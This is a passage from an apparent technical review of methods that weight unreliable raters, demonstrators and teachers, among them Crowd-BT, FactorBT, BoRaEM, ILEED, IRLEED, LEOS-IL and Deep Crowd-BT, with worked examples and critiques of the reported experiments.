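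On the reading task, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of 491 texts. At its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of text pairs correctly, 1.6 percentage points more than plain Bradley–Terry. An earlier model that gave each rater a different amount of noise reached 68.6%. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the raters were perfect, which in this model means they erred no more than the score differences would explain. Each rater made only about 20 comparisons, so many of these estimates may be due to chance.

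Chen and colleagues also used the algorithm to choose which rater should judge which pair next. It selects the pair and rater expected to give the most combined information about the scores and the rater. When they gave no weight to information about the rater, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because bad raters received many of the comparisons. With a suitable weight, the method needed 3% of the reading comparisons to reach 90% of the best accuracy.

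### Does the form of the model matter?

Jin and colleagues compared the two models on data simulated from their own model. Nine raters, three of them more accurate than the rest, compared 20 items. Jin and colleagues measured success by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows results for the largest difference in accuracy between the two groups of raters, with each rater answering about 80% of the questions.

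| Raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Scaled differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| A third of them reversed | 0.614 | 0.967 | 0.966 |

Allowing raters to differ helped greatly, but how the model represented those differences mattered little. Crowd-BT usually scored within about 0.01 of the scaled model, even though the scaled model had generated the data. When all the raters were equally good and answered only 20% of the questions, plain Bradley–Terry scored highest at 0.820, compared with 0.807 for the scaled model and 0.803 for Crowd-BT.

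The models were also hard to separate on real data. Jin and colleagues asked 199 Mechanical Turk workers which of two countries had more people, using 15 countries. Scaled differences reached a tau of 0.790, Crowd-BT 0.771 and Bradley–Terry 0.752, which means they ordered 94, 93 and 92 of the 105 pairs of countries correctly. These are each method's best results over several settings, and an organiser without an answer key could not have known which settings were best.

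*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies scaled differences to language models that judge other models' answers. It lists two limits that also apply to human raters. A single coefficient cannot describe a judge who is reliable on only some subjects, and the framework assumes that judges err independently.

### Biases with a known cause

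Some raters tend to choose the option on the left of the screen. If the organiser places options at random, a rater who always chooses the left option is right about half the time. Crowd-BT then estimates η at about 0.5 and gives that rater's answers almost no weight. A rater who only sometimes picks the left option out of habit also loses influence, even though their other answers are informative.

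FactorBT, the model that Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed, represents the habit explicitly. With probability gₖ, rater k compares the options as in the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, the answer depends only on irrelevant features of the pair:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = gₖ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (1 − gₖ) σ(bₖ · x).

The list x records the features, for instance +1 if option i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and bₖ measures how strongly the rater favors each feature.

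Suppose g = 0.6, b = 2 for the left position, and one option is better by 1. The rater picks the left option 79% of the time when it is the better one and 51% of the time when it is the worse one. An answer of "left" therefore favours the left option by only 1.5 to 1, while an answer of "right", which goes against the rater's habit, favours the right option by 2.3 to 1.

Bugakova and colleagues supplemented the reading data with simulated workers who always chose the left text, adding them until they were as numerous as the real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT also did best with no added workers, which suggests that some real workers favored the text on one side.

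Their other test used search results, which workers judged on a platform owned by the search company Yandex. One data set compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so Google should win. Another compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a distorted query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should win. To the second set, Bugakova and colleagues added equal numbers of workers who always chose the left page and workers who always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both still identified the better engine, but Crowd-BT was more stable, and Bugakova and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that the pages' positions were random but the Yandex page was always meant to be the better one, so a preference for Yandex looked much like a judgement that its results were better.

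FactorBT can correct only for features that the organiser has recorded. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) does not require recorded features. It models each judge's scores as the panel's common scores multiplied by a coefficient for that judge, plus the judge's own deviations. The model can therefore show that the panel ranks B above A while one judge consistently ranks A above B. Estimating separate scores requires each judge's comparisons to connect all the items, which a crowd worker's 20 answers rarely do.

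### BoRaEM: EM for scaled differences

The model multiplies the scores by the coefficients inside the logistic function, so no simple formula gives the best values of both. Jin and colleagues improve them in small alternating steps. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the same model with BoRaEM, an EM algorithm whose individual updates have exact formulas.

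Dawid and Skene's EM treats the true answers as the hidden quantities. BoRaEM instead introduces a hidden random number for each comparison, a Pólya–Gamma variable, purely to simplify the algebra. This replaces each comparison's log-probability with a parabola that touches it at the current estimates and lies below it everywhere else, so raising the sum of the parabolas always raises the likelihood.

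For comparison n, let dₙ be the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one, and let zₙ be the current value of β·dₙ for the rater who made it. The E-step computes the curvature of each parabola,

κₙ = tanh(zₙ/2) / (2zₙ), or ¼ if zₙ = 0.

The M-step then maximises

Q = Σₙ [ ½ β dₙ − ½ κₙ β² dₙ² ],

where β belongs to the rater who made comparison n. With the scores fixed, setting the slope to zero gives each rater's coefficient as

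β = Σₙ dₙ / (2 Σₙ κₙ dₙ²),

summed over that rater's comparisons. With the coefficients fixed, Q is quadratic in the scores, so the best scores solve a set of linear equations, one for each item. The M-step alternates between the two updates until they settle, and the E-step then recalculates the curvatures. After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to average zero, rescales them to a typical size of 1 and adjusts the coefficients to match.

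Suppose a rater judged ten pairs, each with a score difference of 1, and chose the better option seven times. The sum of dₙ is 7 − 3 = 4. Starting from β = 0, every κ is ¼, so the first update gives 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80. The next gives 0.84, and the updates converge to 0.85, which is log(0.7/0.3). BoRaEM also uses a prior that pulls coefficients towards zero. At the default setting, this rater's coefficient would be 0.58, rising to 0.81 after 100 comparisons with the same success rate.

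To analyse the M-step, Shejole and colleagues arrange the products βₖrᵢ in a table with one row per rater and one column per item. The table has rank one, like the covariance matrix in the spectral meta-learner. Each comparison concerns the difference between two entries in one row. Completing the square in Q shows that the M-step looks for the rank-one table that minimises

Σₙ κₙ (β dₙ − 1/(2κₙ))².

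This is a case of matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a table from a limited number of measurements. Shejole and colleagues use existing theorems about this problem to prove that any solution at which the M-step can settle is close to the best one, provided that a rank-one table fits these targets well. The full algorithm, like Dawid and Skene's EM, may still stop short of the best solution, and their proof does not show that the ranking is right.

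Ordinary data are also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. It limits scores to between −0.1 and 0.1 and coefficients to between −1 and 1, so even the best rater chooses the better option at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be a large multiple of the number of raters times the number of items. Yet the proof assumes that a rater who has compared A with B and B with C has not compared A with C. Under that rule, the number of different pairs a rater judges must be smaller than the number of items, so the two conditions can hardly both hold when pairs are chosen at random.

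Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on the reading data and on a set of 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers said which of two faces looked older. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order and the running time.

| Method | Faces | Time | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 0.9 s | 68.04 | 1.4 s |
| FactorBT | 79.16 | 169 s | 69.47 | 101 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 138 s | 70.02 | 84 s |
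| Scaled differences, Jin's algorithm | 79.20 | 83 s | 69.53 | 78 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 6.6 s | 69.59 | 8.3 s |

BoRaEM and Jin's algorithm have almost the same accuracy, as expected, since both fit the same model, but BoRaEM ran about ten times faster. On the faces, modelling the raters gained only 0.2 points over plain Bradley–Terry. The data set's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, so few bad raters remained.

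The models differed more when Shejole and colleagues added bad raters to the face data. The bad raters chose at random, always picked the same side, reversed their answers, or were a mixture of all three types, and they made up to 44% of all raters. The scaled models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy.

In simulations with 500 raters whose coefficients were spread evenly between −1 and 1, BoRaEM, Jin's algorithm and Crowd-BT again did far better than methods that treat raters alike. Such a crowd has no reliable majority to show which end of the ranking is the top. Shejole and colleagues also report that, on the face data, starting all coefficients at a negative value works as well as starting them at the corresponding positive value. Those two starts should produce opposite rankings, so a ranking and its reverse probably receive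 the same score.

When the simulated coefficients were between 0 and 1, so no rater reversed their answers, the advantage depended on the amount of data. With only 2,000 comparisons or four per rater, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items more accurately than BoRaEM, Jin's algorithm or Crowd-BT.

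## 2020 to 2026: from labels to robot demonstrations

We can treat a demonstration as a series of labels. Each state is an item, the demonstrator's action there is its label, and the latent truth is what an expert would do. The goal is to learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) bases its model of demonstrators on this analogy, although labels and actions differ in several ways.

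Forty crowd workers can label the same photograph, but two people steering a robot arm almost never bring it into exactly the same position. Most states therefore have only one label, with no second label to compare it against. As in Khetan and colleagues' method for items with one label, the comparison has to be with a learned model's prediction. Here the model is a policy that has learned from many similar states and predicts what an expert would do in this one. A demonstrator's estimated reliability rises or falls depending on how well their actions match these predictions. Overlap between demonstrators still matters, but the states they visit only need to be similar.

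Each action in a robot task changes the state that follows, whereas mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. A policy with a 1% chance of error at each step has only a 13% chance of completing a 200-step task without one. After an error, it may reach a state that no demonstrator visited, where further errors are more likely, a problem known as compounding error. The dependence of each state on earlier actions also makes demonstrators' skill harder to measure, because clumsy demonstrators get into awkward positions that skilled ones never face.

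Actions are also often continuous quantities, such as the speeds of several joints. Two experts will never choose exactly the same speeds, so a model must measure how far apart their actions are instead of counting agreements. Because conflicting actions can both be right, the latent truth has to be a distribution over actions.

### ILEED: expertise that depends on the state

The method of Beliaev and colleagues, ILEED, adapts Welinder's model of raters who are good at different things. A neural network turns each state s into a vector f(s), which lists how much each of a few hidden skills matters there. Each demonstrator i has a vector ωᵢ, which lists that person's strength in each skill. The demonstrator's expertise in state s is

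ρᵢ(s) = σ( f(s) · ωᵢ ),

a number between 0 and 1. If there are M possible actions and π is the expert's policy, then

P(demonstrator i takes action a in state s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / M.

In other words, the demonstrator acts like the expert with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks an action at random.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with two demonstrators and three actions. One state needs only the first skill, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The first demonstrator's vector is (50, −1.79), which gives an expertise of almost 1 in the state that needs the first skill and 0.14 in the state that needs the second. In the second of these states, an expert chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, while this demonstrator's probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The second demonstrator has the opposite strengths. Behavioural cloning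 averages the two demonstrators' choices, so it gives the best action a probability of only 0.6 in each one-skill state, while ILEED recovers the expert's 0.8.

In the state that needs both skills, the two entries add up to 48.21, so both demonstrators count as nearly perfect. Under this formula, a great strength can make up for a weakness, which would be wrong for a driver who steers well but cannot brake.

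For continuous actions, the expert's policy is a mixture of bell curves, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and another for passing it on the right. A demonstrator with expertise ρ has the same curves, but with their variance divided by ρ. If several demonstrators act in very similar states and the expert's policy there is a single curve, its most likely centre μ satisfies Σᵢ ρᵢ(aᵢ − μ) = 0, so μ is the average of their actions weighted by expertise. An action from someone with ρ = 0.9 counts three times as much as one from someone with ρ = 0.3.

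ILEED adjusts the policy, the state vectors and the demonstrators' vectors together to maximise the log-likelihood of all the recorded actions,

L = Σ log P(demonstrator i takes action a in state s).

With discrete actions, the slope of L shows how the policy learns from each step. It is the slope that behavioural cloning would use, multiplied by

q = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) / [ ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / M ].

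By Bayes' rule, q is the probability that the demonstrator was acting like the expert rather than at random, so computing it corresponds to the E-step in Dawid and Skene's method. Suppose there are four actions and the current policy gives the recorded one a probability of 0.05. If the demonstrator's expertise is 0.95, q is 0.79 and the policy moves towards the unexpected action. If the expertise is 0.6, q is 0.23 and the action has little effect. When every demonstrator has an expertise of 1, q is always 1 and ILEED becomes behavioural cloning.

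### Careless demonstrators or a varied expert

Suppose a demonstrator chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time. The demonstrator could have expertise 0.6 while the expert always chooses that action, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The demonstrator could also have expertise 1 while the expert chooses that action 80% of the time. Every expertise between 0.6 and 1 fits equally well if the expert's probability of choosing the action is adjusted to match.

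Subtracting 1/M from both sides of ILEED's formula shows why:

P(demonstrator i takes a in s) − 1/M = ρᵢ(s) [ π(a | s) − 1/M ].

The data determine only the product on the right, just as pairwise comparisons determine only the product of a rationality coefficient and a score difference. But the data do determine the ratio of two demonstrators' expertise. If a second demonstrator chooses the first action 65% of the time in the same state, that person has half the first demonstrator's expertise, whatever the expert's policy is.

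The ambiguity is harmless if the robot always takes the most probable action, because all the policies that fit the data rank the actions in the same order. A robot that samples its actions would choose the wrong one one-fifth of the time if it learned the 80/20 policy and the true expert always chose the first action.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that the policy is unique if the state vectors are known, every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state, and each state's vector is a combination of other states' vectors. Lowering everyone's expertise in one state then changes it in others, and usually no set of changes fits every state. The proof does not establish uniqueness when each demonstrator has a single expertise for all states, because all the expertise values can still be multiplied by the same factor, as long as none exceeds 1 and the policy's probabilities stay valid.

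Expertise cannot be negative in ILEED, so the model has no exact label-swap ambiguity and also cannot represent a demonstrator who consistently does the opposite of the right thing.

### Four experiments

Beliaev and colleagues first used MiniGrid, small simulated worlds where an agent moves across a grid to do tasks such as avoiding obstacles or fetching a key to unlock a door. They trained an expert policy for each world and made ten demonstrators by mixing in random actions. The table gives the average reward, which has a maximum of about 1. "Competent" demonstrators followed the expert 99% of the time, and the others in the first two rows followed it 1% of the time.

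| Demonstrators | Obstacles: cloning | Obstacles: ILEED | Unlock: cloning | Unlock: ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten competent | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Five of ten competent | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All ten competent | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Expertise spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

These demonstrators made errors in exactly the way ILEED assumes. ILEED's large lead in the third row is surprising, because the ten demonstrators were equally competent and there were no differences in skill to discover. Part of its advantage must come from something else. Perhaps the random-action term keeps rare slips from distorting the policy.

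ILEED can also stop at a poor solution, as EM can. In a world with lava, a single run produced a policy better than the best demonstrator in 63% of trials. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood out of 20 raised this to 95%.

The second experiment used human data from Robomimic, a collection that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) remotely controlled a simulated robot arm and recorded 50 demonstrations each per task. In the Square task, the arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Beliaev and colleagues gave each operator a single expertise level and compared ILEED with BC-RNN, a form of behavioural cloning whose network uses information from recent states. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

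| Operators in the training data | BC-RNN | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Adequate | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Experienced | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Adequate and experienced | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

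The gain was largest within pairs of similar operators and vanished when all six contributed, although under the model, estimating expertise should help most when the operators' skills differ. The gain also shrank as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300, so ILEED may mainly help when data are scarce. Its lead over the best earlier method was even smaller in two of the rows, where Mandlekar and colleagues had reached 44.7% with the inexperienced operators and 52.0% with the adequate ones by splitting the task between a high-level and a low-level policy.

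The measurements are noisy too. Each figure averages three training runs of 50 attempts, which alone gives a standard error of about four points. The procedure, which follows Mandlekar and colleagues, also scores each run by its best result at any point in training, and this favours lucky results. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraEval* that, under this procedure and on the same task, training BC-RNN on only the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.0% to 82.7%. When they tested only the final policies, with 200 attempts each and a different random seed, success was one point lower with the shortest demonstrations, at 66.2% against 67.2%. An average gain of 4.8 points under the older procedure is therefore weak evidence.

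The third experiment tested whether ILEED can recover known skill. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million online chess games and sorted the players into five groups by rating. They gave ILEED the group that made each move but not the ratings. Its expertise estimates, from the lowest-rated group to the highest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The order is right, although the top two groups are nearly tied. Each "demonstrator" was a fifth of a huge database, so the test is weak evidence of how well ILEED can rank individuals from 50 recordings. The learned policy played badly but lost less per move than plain cloning, 3.27 pawns against 4.00.

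Letting expertise vary between states improved performance only in the fourth experiment, which Beliaev and colleagues designed around separate skills. They placed three MiniGrid worlds one after another and simulated three demonstrators, each an expert in one world. In the other two worlds, each demonstrator followed the expert policy with probability b and otherwise acted at random.

| b | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
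|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At b = 0.01, ILEED scored only 0.19 with a single expertise level per demonstrator. It scored 0.10, the same as plain cloning, when the demonstrations were not labeled by demonstrator. A single expertise level cannot help much here because each demonstrator is good in one world out of three, so they look alike on average.

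### When a bad habit looks like expertise

ILEED treats poor skill as randomness, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose ten demonstrators face a situation with four possible actions. Three always take the right action, A, and seven always take the same wrong action, B. If each acts once, the log-likelihood is highest, at −4.2, when the expert always chooses B, the seven have an expertise near 1 and the three have an expertise near 0. It is −6.1 for an expert who chooses A 30% of the time and B otherwise, and −9.7 for the true expert, who always chooses A. ILEED would therefore learn to choose B every time, whereas behavioural cloning would learn to choose it 70% of the time.

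Dawid and Skene's full confusion matrix can describe such a habit, with one row for each action that the expert might take. If a single demonstrator turns left whenever right is correct, comparison with the other demonstrators reveals this, and that person's left turns become evidence for turning right. ILEED can only lower the person's estimated expertise towards zero, which discards this evidence. The matrix does not solve the problem when most demonstrators share the habit, because the model may fit the actions equally well whether it treats the majority or the minority as mistaken. Starting the estimation from the majority's choices then favours the wrong answer.

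The matrix is also impractical for robots. If an action consists of seven numbers, each with ten possible levels, there are ten million possible actions, and each demonstrator's matrix has about a hundred trillion entries. Even a matrix that large would describe a demonstrator as having the same habits in every state, but a bad habit, such as releasing an object too early, usually occurs in only one situation.

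Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested ILEED on errors that were not random. They simulated six demonstrators for each of four virtual robots. Between 10% and 90% of a demonstrator's steps came from a fully trained policy, and the rest came from an early, clumsy version. ILEED did better than behavioural cloning on two robots and worse on the other two. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it earned a reward of 1,428, compared with 1,342 for cloning and 6,766 for the fully trained policy. Compounding error probably hurt both methods, so the test does not isolate the effect of the error model, but ILEED made none of the large gains it had achieved when demonstrators erred at random.

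Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared the damage done by the two kinds of error. The experiment simulated a robot arm that carries an object to a goal, with 40% of the demonstrations spoiled. When the faults were mostly shaky movements and recordings that stopped early, the trained policy succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 72% after training on clean data. Filtering out statistical outliers recovered almost all of the difference, although these results varied widely between runs. When the faulty demonstrations instead dropped the object halfway, the policy succeeded in 36% of attempts, compared with 63% for clean data, and the best filter raised this only to 48%. Bedi explains that random wobbles cancel out over many demonstrations, while the same wrong action at the same moment does not. ILEED models random errors, which seem to do less harm.

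### VILD and IRLEED: learning the goal instead

An earlier method, *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), also treats errors as noise but does more to address compounding error. It assumes that each demonstrator intends the expert's action but executes it with Gaussian noise, whose size depends on the demonstrator. Tangkaratt and colleagues call it "naive" to fit this model directly, as a version of Raykar's rater model for continuous actions, because the resulting policy would still suffer from compounding error. VILD instead estimates the noise together with a reward function that explains the intended actions. It then trains the policy by trial and error in a simulator, where the policy can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

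With ten simulated demonstrators of HalfCheetah, a running robot, VILD reached a reward of 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best existing method. It also ranked the ten demonstrators accurately. Much of its advantage came from drawing more training examples from the demonstrators it rated highly; without this step, its reward was 1,848. VILD models the noise as centred on the intended action, so it would also treat a habit that all the demonstrators share as the expert's intention.

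Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, added a way to describe consistent mistakes. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator i pursues a personal reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is a personal bias. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability

P(a | s) ∝ exp( βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) ),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value of action a under the personal reward and βᵢ is a rationality coefficient. A low βᵢ describes someone who acts erratically, and a large εᵢ describes someone who reliably pursues the wrong goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that ILEED corresponds to the special case in which nobody has a bias and the model ignores how actions change the state.

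IRLEED and ILEED were tested on a simulated lunar lander, without any training in the simulator. When the demonstrators were erratic but unbiased, IRLEED earned 1.18 times the best demonstrator's reward and ILEED earned 1.06 times. When the demonstrators were also biased, IRLEED earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's reward and ILEED earned 0.84 times.

IRLEED can correct personal biases but not shared ones. A demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the sum of the shared reward r and the personal bias εᵢ, so the model could set r to zero and put everything into the biases. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared size of the biases, which pulls r towards the average of the personal rewards. The method can therefore attribute one person's needless detours to that person's bias, but detours that everyone takes become part of r. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid-world simulations,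 the biases averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out.

### People, trajectories or single actions

Robot-learning research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly scored trajectories (complete recordings of single demonstrations) rather than people. Xu and colleagues list methods that rate a trajectory by its smoothness, how much variety it adds, how well its states predict its actions, or its effect on the trained policy. One project sorts recordings of T-shirt folding by duration. *TUCO* (2026), a method for choosing simulated demonstrations, cites newer work that scores individual frames and short segments of actions.

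The Robomimic recordings show why scoring each person may not be enough. Xu and colleagues trained policies on subsets of the 300 Square demonstrations, all of them successful. Of the shortest 75, the two experienced operators made 60 and the two inexperienced ones made three. The policy trained on these 75 succeeded in 63.0% of attempts, hardly more than the 62.5% for a random 75. Two other selections contained the same number of recordings from each skill group, yet the policies trained on them succeeded in 47.0% and 58.0% of attempts, so who made the recordings cannot explain the whole difference.

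Trajectory scores have not clearly solved the problem either. When Xu and colleagues trained on half of their 300 demonstrations, the shortest half gave 76.5% success and the least jerky half gave 77.6%, compared with 70.7% for a random half. Training on all 300 gave 79.7%, and no selection beat this by a statistically significant margin. The best selection, with 225 demonstrations, reached 82.4%, so a modest gain remains possible. Weak demonstrators' recordings can still be useful because they cover more situations. Mandlekar and colleagues raised BC-RNN's success from 66.0% to 73.3% by adding the inexperienced operators' 100 recordings to the experienced operators' 100.

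A demonstration's value also depends on what else is in the data, because even a perfect recording adds little if there are already many like it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore estimates how each demonstration affects the finished policy's reward. It argues that training scores a policy on how well it matches recorded actions, whereas the user cares whether the robot completes the task. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also selects demonstrations by their estimated influence, and checks the selection by counting how many of the chosen recordings succeeded. That check cannot rank recordings that all succeeded, like those in the multi-operator Robomimic data.

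Influence estimates take a lot of computing and can be unstable. Xu and colleagues tested a method called CUPID, which adds up a demonstration's estimated influence on successful attempts and subtracts its influence on failed ones. Scoring the 300 Square recordings took about 36 hours on a graphics processor. They repeated the scoring with three separately trained policies, and the rankings correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.31).

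A single score for a trajectory can also miss a brief but important fault. In Bedi's experiment, demonstrations that dropped the object were faulty at one decisive point, but their movements looked smooth. The smoothness score rated them above clean demonstrations about three times out of four. Scores that compared the arm's path with those of other demonstrations detected the fault much more often.

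Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, scores both people and single actions. It assumes that a share αᵢ of demonstrator i's steps comes from an expert policy and the rest from one poor policy that all the demonstrators have in common. A classifier learns to guess who produced each step. Steps that come mostly from skilled demonstrators are probably expert steps. If f is the probability that a step is expert and everyone contributed equally many steps, then

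P(demonstrator i produced the step) ∝ αᵢ f + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f).

For two demonstrators with α = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an expert step comes from the first with probability 0.9, and a poor step comes from the first with probability 0.1. LEOS-IL alternates between fitting f with the αᵢ fixed and setting each αᵢ to the share of demonstrator i's steps with f above 0.5.

Replacing f with 1 − f and every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ leaves the formula unchanged, which is the label-swap ambiguity. Pan and colleagues resolved it by asking an expert to check five steps, and found that checking one was nearly enough. In the example with actions A and B, LEOS-IL could separate the two groups of demonstrators, and one answer from an expert would then show that the group of three was right.

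In the test where the demonstrators' shares of expert steps ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL estimated those shares almost exactly and earned a reward of 6,085 on Ant. When only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were expert, it overestimated the shares, and only 52% of the steps it marked as expert were correctly marked. A second stage, in which the robot practises in the simulator while the method keeps revising its scores, raised that figure to 98%.

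That second stage requires an estimate of the share of steps to treat as expert, which Pan and colleagues set to the true average. When the true share was 10%, assuming 20% reduced the reward on Ant from 5,932 to 1,757, while assuming 5% made almost no difference, so a low guess is safer. The assumption that demonstrators share one poor policy is harder to satisfy. It held exactly for these simulated demonstrators, whose steps came from two computer policies, but six people controlling a robot arm may each have their own bad habits.

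## 2021 to 2026: agents trained by several teachers

People can often judge behaviour they could not demonstrate. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, give the example of a sports fan who appreciates moves that only a professional could make. Comparisons can therefore come from many more people than demonstrations can, but some of those people will be careless or confused.

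Training an agent from comparisons usually alternates between two stages. Teachers compare short recordings of the agent's behaviour, and the learner fits a reward model to their choices. The model gives each step a reward r(s, a), and a recording's score is the sum over its steps:

R = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The agent then practises until the reward model gives it a high reward, and the teachers compare recordings of its new behaviour. A mistake in the reward model therefore changes both what the agent does and which recordings the teachers see next.

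### Choosing a teacher whose reliability is known

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* assumes that the learner knows every teacher's rationality coefficient β, and works out which teacher to consult about each pair. An item's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two items at random.
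2. For each teacher, calculate how accurate the distribution would be, on average, after that teacher's answer.
3. Consult the teacher with the lowest expected error.
4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule.

A less rational teacher is often a better choice than the most rational one. Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B, but the scores could differ by either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. A perfectly rational teacher chooses A in both cases, so the answer gives no information about the size of the difference. A teacher with β = 1 chooses A 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. The probability of the smaller difference therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.76 if this teacher chooses B, and falls to 0.41 if the teacher chooses A. These sizes matter when an agent has to trade one goal against another, such as a little speed for a lot of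 safety.

The paper tests the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose coefficients range evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, choosing the teacher by expected error gave more accurate rewards than choosing at random or always consulting either the most rational teacher or the one with β = 1. The method consulted highly rational teachers at first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

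The simulation probably exaggerates the value of irrational teachers. Given its ranges for features and weights, two random restaurants typically differ in score by about 30, so even a teacher with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake. Only teachers near the bottom of the β range make informative mistakes. If the score differences were smaller, teachers with higher β would make such mistakes too.

The paper also proves that the distribution converges to the true weights as the number of random questions grows without limit, if the teachers' coefficients are positive and finite.

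All of this depends on knowing β, because without it a choice of B could mean either that the difference is small or that the teacher is careless. *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, which builds on this work, also allows teachers to differ in expertise and consultation cost.

### Estimating the coefficients

*Relatively Rational* (2024) estimates the coefficients and the items' scores together, assuming that the scores are the same for all teachers. It can then find the ratios between the coefficients from the teachers' answers to shared pairs, without test questions.

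The paper also analyses what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that all teachers are equally rational. Suppose A beats B by 1 and C beats D by 1. A teacher with β = 2 compares A with B and chooses A 88% of the time, while a teacher with β = 0.5 compares C with D and chooses C 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both would estimate the differences as 2 and 0.5. An agent trained on these estimates would accept D instead of C in order to get A instead of B, although the true differences are equal. If both teachers judged a mixture of all the pairs, the errors in the estimates would partly average out.

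In the paper's experiments, agents used the learned scores as rewards for choosing actions, and estimating the coefficients gave better results than assuming they were equal.

### Several answers to each pair

When several teachers answer the same question, each answer can help check the others. Zhang and Kashima use this in Deep Crowd-BT, which extends Crowd-BT. In Crowd-BT, each rater reverses answers with a fixed probability. Deep Crowd-BT keeps the formula but gives every answer its own reliability ηᵢ.

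A recording's score is its average reward per step instead of the sum. A neural network calculates ηᵢ from the teacher's identity, the other teachers' identities and answers on the same pair, and the reward model's current prediction for that pair. Including the prediction lets reliability depend on how close the two recordings' scores are.

Training begins by treating every answer as correct and setting every ηᵢ close to 0.99. It then alternates between improving the reward model and the reliability network. Like Crowd-BT's, this starting point assumes that most teachers are right. The risk of flexible reliabilities is that if several answers contradict the reward model, training can lower their reliability instead of using them to correct the model.

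Zhang and Kashima tested the method on recordings from four Atari video games. They simulated 2,500 teachers whose fixed probabilities of answering correctly averaged 70%. Each teacher judged at most 20 pairs, and each pair received at most ten answers. An agent then learned from the recordings and the estimated rewards, without playing the game. It learned faster in all four games with Deep Crowd-BT's rewards than with rewards from plain Bradley–Terry or majority votes, and it performed better overall in two, Seaquest and Enduro.

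These teachers erred equally often on close and distant pairs, so the test could not show whether it helps to let reliability depend on closeness. Majority voting should have been hard to beat on pairs with many answers, because the most common answer among ten such teachers is right about 97% of the time. The gain therefore probably came from pairs with fewer answers.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combines the teachers' answers into a single label per pair before training the reward model. Every teacher answers every question, and the spectral meta-learner weights their votes by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The reward model then learns from the winning answers as if one teacher had given them. The process repeats as the agent improves, with new weights each time.

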